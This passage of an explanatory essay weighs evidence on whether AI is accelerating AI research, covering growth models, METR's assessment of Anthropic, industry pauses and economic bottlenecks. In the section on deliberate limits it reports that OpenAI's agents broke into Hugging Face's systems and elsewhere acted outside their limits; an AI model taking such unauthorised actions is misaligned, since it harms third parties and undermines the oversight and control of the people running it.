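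Adding agents can speed up research, but only until each step takes as long as a single attempt. Suppose one agent has a 1 per cent chance each week of finding the next idea, so the average wait is 100 weeks. If a hundred agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given week is 63 per cent, and the average wait falls to about a week and a half. A thousand agents would still take about a week, because no attempt takes less. To get the full benefit, the agents must think differently from one another and recognise a good idea when they find it, and copies of one model may do neither well.

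Liang names several developments that would refute the model. The most likely is AI that learns while it works, as people do, so that decisions that are new at the start of a project become routine by the end. Human effort might then grow much more slowly than the project. The model also assumes that people decide what the project is for, so it applies least to the fully autonomous research that an intelligence explosion would require.

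### Millions of machine researchers

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that a large enough number of AI systems that do research could overcome these obstacles. Its many authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Companies can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more people. Those AI researchers would help build better successors, and the workforce would grow again. The authors think this could outweigh both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate, though they call the evidence "preliminary".

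Research effort may grow much less than the number of researchers. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, where labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, a thousand times as many researchers produce ten times the research effort. The gain may be much smaller if labour and computing power are complements. AI copies of researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer chips for experiments.

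The GovAI economist Karthik Tadepalli has tested part of the case. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to growth models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that are complements, and AI can do only some of them. Self-sustaining acceleration then has two requirements:

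- Capability: the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest.
- Efficiency: the work that AI gets out of each chip must grow fast enough, or a fixed supply of chips will have to cover more and more tasks.

Neither requirement can make up for the other. Copying an AI addresses the second, but even a million copies cannot do a task that the original cannot do.

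To estimate the first, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Judging by the mix of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both requirements hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, but Tadepalli does not regard this figure as the probability of an explosion.

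Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations. This contradicts Liang, who thinks judgement is the scarce input. Liang and Tadepalli disagree because they define hard tasks differently. Tadepalli assumes longer tasks are harder, but choosing the next research question may take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can write software for days. If such short but difficult decisions are common, the capability estimate is too high. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it tests only whether machine labour can replace human labour. GovAI's argument remains a serious possibility after that test, but the other bottlenecks could still hold back automated research.

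### Deliberate limits

All these estimates assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, but in 2026 some chose not to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools.

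In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. GovAI proposes a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow, powers to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

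A short pause changes a forecast less than one might expect. If efficiency triples every year, a company that stops for two weeks ends up about 4 per cent behind where it would have been. If efficiency doubles every three days, as it might late in an intelligence explosion, the same pause leaves the company's efficiency 25 times lower than it would have been, but the company still reaches any given level only two weeks later. Researchers may also keep looking for better algorithms while training is on hold. OpenAI's September pause was more disruptive to such research because AI agents need tools to do it.

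Regular pauses have a larger effect. If every new generation of AI had to pass a two-week safety review before it could work on the next, there could be at most 26 generations a year. As Ord showed, a minimum generation time rules out infinite capability by any given date. A speed limit would also prevent runaway growth but could still allow very fast progress. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies take special precautions before exceeding a threshold such as five times the recent pace. If efficiency now triples each year, a laboratory at that threshold would triple it five times in a year, a 243-fold improvement.

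OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents acted outside their limits. Companies that give more of their research to such agents may have more incidents, and therefore more reasons to pause, so a forecaster should not treat automation and pauses as independent. Competition discourages pauses, since a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-driven explosion at between 30 and 60 per cent once AI can do all AI research, provided "human social factors" do not prevent it. A forecaster who takes the middle of that range, 45 per cent, and sees a one-in-three chance that companies or governments would impose effective limits would put the overall probability at 30 per cent.

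## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume that AI does all the research, but no laboratory works that way yet. People still run AI research with a great deal of help from AI. Several groups have tried to measure how much AI helps, and their results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Better models and poor data explain some of this range, but much of it arises because the groups measured different things.

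AI usually speeds up a whole laboratory less than it speeds up a single task. If AI makes coding three times faster, and coding takes up a third of a researcher's week, then by Amdahl's law the researcher does about 1.3 times as much work. If researchers' labour has a weight of one-third in the laboratory's research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, total effort rises by only about 9 per cent. An engineer could therefore be right to report a threefold gain even if a manager at the same company correctly sees almost no change.

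### Code and delegated work

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude's share of the code can differ from its share of the programming work. Compilers, for example, have produced nearly all of the world's machine code for decades, but people don't credit them with nearly all of the programming.

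In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as they had before AI tools became common. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

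Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated what eight times as much code means for research. Assuming each line was as useful and concise as before 2025, he applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic.

A simplified calculation shows how such an inference works. If 1 per cent more code raises a researcher's output by a third of a per cent, eight times as much code doubles the output. If the gain is half a per cent, output grows 2.8-fold. But if AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the useful code has grown only fourfold, and the first result falls from a doubling to a 1.6-fold increase. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

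Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, the company put this share at 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, based on ratings by its own models. Even if accurate, the share is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with much of the other 74 per cent, and the share doesn't measure how much time that saves.

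OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The system is a real advance on a coding assistant, but OpenAI made the measurements itself.

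### What researchers report about themselves

Unlike counts of code, researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them can cover their whole job. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure of value, and a median of three times as fast. METR had expected speed to overstate value. For example, a researcher might draw charts three times faster but spend the time saved on extra charts of little value.

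The respondents also estimated that the gain was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times in March 2027. By these estimates, the value of their work with AI rose by about half in the first year and would rise by only a quarter in the second.

METR found the answers mostly consistent with one another and considered only 3 per cent of respondents anomalous enough to exclude. However, most respondents could still have made the same error. METR doubts the size of the reported gains partly because its own staff gave lower estimates than other respondents.

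Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that for a fourfold gain to be literally true, Anthropic would have to be equally willing to keep its AI or to swap it for technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it had believed the claim.

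In informal polls in October 2026, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and because a gain for individuals may not speed up the company as a whole.

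METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such answers when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

### Timing developers at work

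That earlier research included a 2025 trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on the large open-source projects that METR studied. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for and recorded their screens. Most of the programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

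The programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, a Japanese article about the trial, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the programmers still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. If they meant that AI had saved a fifth of the time, they thought a job that took 100 minutes without AI took 80 minutes with it, when it took 119.

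A randomised trial avoids the worst problem of self-reports, because the tasks done with AI are chosen at random and the work is timed. But the interval around the 19 per cent slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, and the participants already knew their code very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The models are also long out of date. The result is now mainly useful as a warning that skilled people can badly misjudge their own speed.

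METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools (METR 2026). The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up, and after talking to participants, METR thinks AI likely helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before. It calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The study also forbade AI on some tasks, so the programmers who benefit most from AI had the most reason to decline and may be missing from the results.

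The best method for measuring how much AI speeds up individual tasks has produced no reliable figure for the models of late 2026. Even a perfect trial using this method would measure only how quickly people finish tasks, and a laboratory could finish its tasks twice as quickly without discovering twice as much.

### How fast the models improve

A laboratory's main output is better models, so if AI speeds up the whole research process, the models should improve faster, whatever individual researchers believe about their own productivity. But the rate of improvement also depends on how many chips and researchers the company adds and on whether somebody has a good idea, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

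Progress has already accelerated once for reasons that probably had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizons also began to grow 40 per cent faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. The workers in METR's survey estimated their gain from AI at only 1.3 times even in March 2025, so AI assistance can hardly explain much of the 2024 acceleration.

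In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found that three had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index built from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. AI companies have not recently focused on training models for these conditions, which may explain the lack of acceleration. If so, some of the acceleration on the other three measures came from companies' choices about what to train for. Epoch AI also notes that, within a few months, companies increased the computing power they used to answer questions, expanded reinforcement learning and taught models to reason at length, which makes the effects of these changes difficult to separate.

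The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to growing use of reinforcement learning. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because a company that uses 1 per cent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold only twice before it reaches 100 per cent.

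Time horizons are too uncertain to test this prediction well. Of the 31 tasks that take people more than eight hours, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend changes somewhat with the choice of tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, which appeared to double the previous record, but Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 would have been slightly worse than the previous record holder.

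### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)

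METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and Anthropic's own analyses of its progress. It also saw how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents and how efficient its algorithms had become. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

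METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this conclusion mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the growth rate since October 2025 as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
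|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers random error within one method, while the third row shows how the result changes with the method. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. The range across methods deserves more weight than the interval because nobody knows which method is right.

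A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in about two. Anthropic calculates that its leading models previously gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. If doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, as on Epoch AI's index, that yearly gain matches the effect of using eight times the training compute. At 1.9 times that pace, the yearly gain matches the effect of using about fifty times the compute.

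METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor comparison. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the gain on messier work could be smaller.

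Unreleased models raise the estimated acceleration. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher one because it included newer models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, although somebody who looks only at public models could still see one. Anthropic's figures partly fit the single-jump view. Mythos Preview scored almost six points above the company's earlier trend, but the later Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above it.

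#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it calls this estimate very uncertain. It also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that such contributions will soon matter more.

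If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase in growth, it made progress about 1.6 times as fast, a smaller effect than the doubled rate suggests. Growth rose to 1.9 times the earlier rate, and 80 per cent of the additional 0.9 is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, growth would have been 1.18 times the earlier rate, and 1.9 is about 1.6 times that.

This is far below the twelvefold gain that employees reported, but the two can be reconciled. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, a real twelvefold gain in labour would raise total effort about 2.3 times. METR considered the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling caused by AI. The agreement may be a coincidence, given the poor quality of the polls, and it depends on a weight that nobody has measured well.

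Ruling out training compute still leaves several explanations besides AI, including more researchers, more experiments and a good new training method. METR had data on many of these, but readers cannot check how it got from the data to 80 per cent. That figure is a guess, though one informed by better access than any other outside group has had.

#### Bottlenecks

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. Compute for experiments matters most to the argument between Whitfill and Wu and their critics. If extra research labour achieved nothing without more experiments, AI assistance could not have sped up Anthropic's research much unless it also made experiments better or less compute-intensive.

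The finding is tentative. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment. Twelve months is also a short time, so a limit could still appear later. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

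Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. These reasons are plausible, but they would justify keeping almost anything secret. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

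METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data and did some of the analysis. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it might have wanted investors to hear that its research was accelerating. It might equally have wanted regulators to hear that the risks were under control. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff disagreed about some of the evidence but still believed that the rate of improvement had doubled.

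### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR's other document of 5 November compares what Anthropic published with what it knew. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in this assessment than before. According to Benzinga (2026), the models scored so well on the company's most concrete tests that those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

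The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

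The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. "Less than two" was therefore accurate but misleading, since readers could have taken it to mean anything from 1.1 upwards. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

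Anthropic's safety rules include an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's rules, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

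### Why a doubled pace could still fade

Anthropic's outside inputs did not stay fixed, so a doubled rate of progress does not show self-sustaining acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute growing at its old pace can still account for much of each year's progress.

A feedback loop can double the pace of AI progress even if it dies out. If new staff and chips produce one unit of progress a year, and AI helps each gain lead to another half its size, the total comes to two units a year. But progress would slow if a company stopped adding staff and chips.

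On the scale from the growth models, where a loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, this loop has a strength of 0.5. In general:

steady pace with AI ÷ pace without AI = 1 / (1 − strength of the loop)

The table applies the formula to METR's range of estimates and to 1.6, the figure that results if AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. The other rows assume AI caused all of it.

| Pace compared with no help from AI | Strength of the loop |
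|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.29 |
| 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 2.9 | 0.66 |

All of these are below the threshold. So is the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which was 9 per cent per ECI point when 15 per cent was needed. But the formula holds only if the loop has reached a steady pace. A loop above the threshold would also pass through 1.9 before reaching higher rates, and one year of data is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The loop may also be getting stronger, because each new model can do more of the research than the last.

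If the pace at Anthropic kept rising while its staff and computing power grew only as fast as before, that would be better evidence of a loop near or above the threshold. This test may be hard to carry out because the outside inputs are also growing faster. Revenue pays for computing power, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

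Even that trend is less clear than it looks. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rose, the combined revenue grew faster, even though neither company's growth rate had increased. A measure of AI capabilities across all developers could speed up in the same way if the fastest-improving company took the lead.

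### What forecasters infer

Most people who follow the subject closely took METR's assessment as a reason to expect faster progress. Lorica considers the central finding significant despite the limits on METR's access. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because the companies had already been reporting similar results. He writes that a simple extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

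Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation by the end of that year is plausible. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August reaches 51 per cent in February 2027 and 100 per cent about a year later. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 92 per cent in February 2027. Both curves assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. If choosing research questions is the last task to be automated, the index could climb quickly to 90 per cent and then stay there for years.

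Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, pointed out that AI companies have stronger models than the public does, and he estimates that they run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power. Public benchmarks may therefore not show an acceleration until months after it begins. McCandlish, who can see the internal models, was more restrained than many outsiders. He wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He summarized METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself, although the pace could increase further.

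The GovAI paper by Hinton, Bengio, Clark and others appeared in September, before METR finished its work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also a co-author, so senior people at two competing laboratories helped write the warning. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

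Many of these dates fall in 2027 or 2028, but the forecasts are not independent, because the forecasters read one another's work and extrapolate from the progress of a small number of models at the same few companies. If the recent pace came from a temporary source, such as the expansion of reinforcement learning, most of the forecasts would be too early.

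## Whether faster AI research brings faster innovation elsewhere

A laboratory can double the pace at which its AI models improve without producing the longer lives, new materials or molecular machines that transhumanists want. Progress in those areas depends on whether better models are also better at medicine and engineering, and on how quickly people can test and use the models' output.

### Narrow and broad capability

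Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability a model needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs to do useful work across the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. A company could therefore have a self-sustaining loop that makes its models ever better at speeding up training code, but hardly better at running a hospital. This might happen if larger training runs were enough for models to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other kinds of work required data that nobody had collected.

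The gap depends on how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency passes through to broad capability. If the passthrough (the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent) stays constant, broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. If it changes, the condition for broad capability to accelerate by itself becomes:

total elasticity + percentage change in passthrough per 1% of efficiency > 1

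The total elasticity determines whether AI research accelerates. Suppose it is 1.2, but passthrough falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, so the sum is 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 15 per cent, while the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 7 per cent. AI research speeds up, but the rest of the economy improves more and more slowly.

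Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could plausibly cover every kind of work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and that the gains might later spread to other work.

Even in programming, code can pass a test without being useful. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of the code by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench.

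### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, attacks a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins by courier and has a working nanodevice two days later.

Kelly answered that nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", and a simulated cell is useful only after researchers have checked it against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

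He did not deny that machines could surpass people or that they would speed up science, but he objected to the idea that results would follow within days. Kelly (2017) later argued more generally that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Protein folding was a good test of his argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, learned to predict the shapes of proteins well enough to win its creators a Nobel Prize. But it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and its success did not lead to a nanodevice within two days.

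### What Amodei thinks intelligence can speed up

Anthropic's chief executive took up the same problem in 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit it:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals develop at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
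- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already do.
- Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what anyone may do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Since most of these discoveries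 don't depend on one another, AI could work on many at once.

To see how Kelly's and Amodei's claims differ, suppose a project needs 20 successive experiments, with a month of thinking before each one, and AI does that thinking a hundred times faster.

| | Human researchers | AI thinks 100 times faster | AI also needs only 5 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each experiment takes an hour | 20 months | 1 week | 2 days |
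| Each experiment takes three months | 80 months | 60 months | 15 months |

Kelly's argument explains why faster thinking saves only a quarter of the time when experiments are slow. Amodei's forecast depends on the last column, where AI chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them. His evidence for that is suggestive but has a weakness, because important discoveries often look obvious afterwards, and so do many ideas that failed. Missing data may also have caused some of the delay with CRISPR, since biologists needed enough virus genomes to recognise that bacteria were storing pieces of them.

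Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months.

Faster AI research helps less with ageing, the disease transhumanists most want to cure, because a trial that measures whether people live longer takes decades, however strong the drug. Amodei guesses that AI-driven biology could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but says this may require reliable biomarkers, measurements that quickly show whether a treatment slows ageing. He places mind uploading outside his 5-to-10-year window. Transformation within days, which some early Extropians expected, seems impossible to him, and he is "very skeptical" of even a century of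 biological progress in one year.

### Weak links

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a related argument about the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. They suggested that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea comes from the economist William Baumol, who noticed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy.

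Suppose people always consume factory goods and nursing care in equal amounts, and each takes an hour of work per unit at first. Productivity doubles every ten years in factories and never changes in nursing.

| Year | Hours for one unit of each | Total output | Growth over the previous decade | Share of workers in factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
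| 20 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 | 1.125 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |

Factory technology improves at a constant rate, but the economy's growth slows because nursing takes up more and more of the work. As with Amdahl's law, output can at most double. That limit rises only if machines also take over some of the nursing. If they take over half of it and keep improving, the limit rises to four times the original output.

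Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He has also applied the argument to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US output. If everything else stayed the same, an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

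In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti then estimated how much automation has contributed to past growth. They found that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' at the same kind of task. Automation helps growth mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, summarises their results as showing that automation explains about half of past growth, and that AI may eventually cause explosive growth, but weak links delay it by 75 years.

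Jones and Tonetti's paper forecasts much slower growth than most people in AI expect. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) contrasts the optimists' hopes with the paper's forecasts, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion may become detectable only after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

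The two camps mostly disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. The software example assumes nothing else changes, but a sufficiently capable AI would also do accounting, design and much of management. If machines took over half of all the work in an economy at no cost, output would double even if nothing else improved. Spread over ten years, that doubling would mean growth of about 7 per cent a year, more than three times the long-run US rate. Weak links therefore rule out sustained explosive growth while people still do essential work, but they don't rule out a decade of growth at this rate.

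### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to transform the economy, ordinary statistics should show some signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) built a model in which growth accelerates because information capital (computers, software and the like) can easily replace labour. With a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth rises sharply after about 70 years. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that innovation never speeds up in this model. Growth accelerates only because production relies more and more on capital.

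Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and concluded that the singularity was not near. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues now update three of the tests every month. The table's last column gives the 1 July 2026 ratings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Test | Nordhaus's early result | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked; hard to estimate |
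| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | Not tracked; the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital makes up a rising share of capital | Positive | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity | Negative | Not tracked; no regular data |

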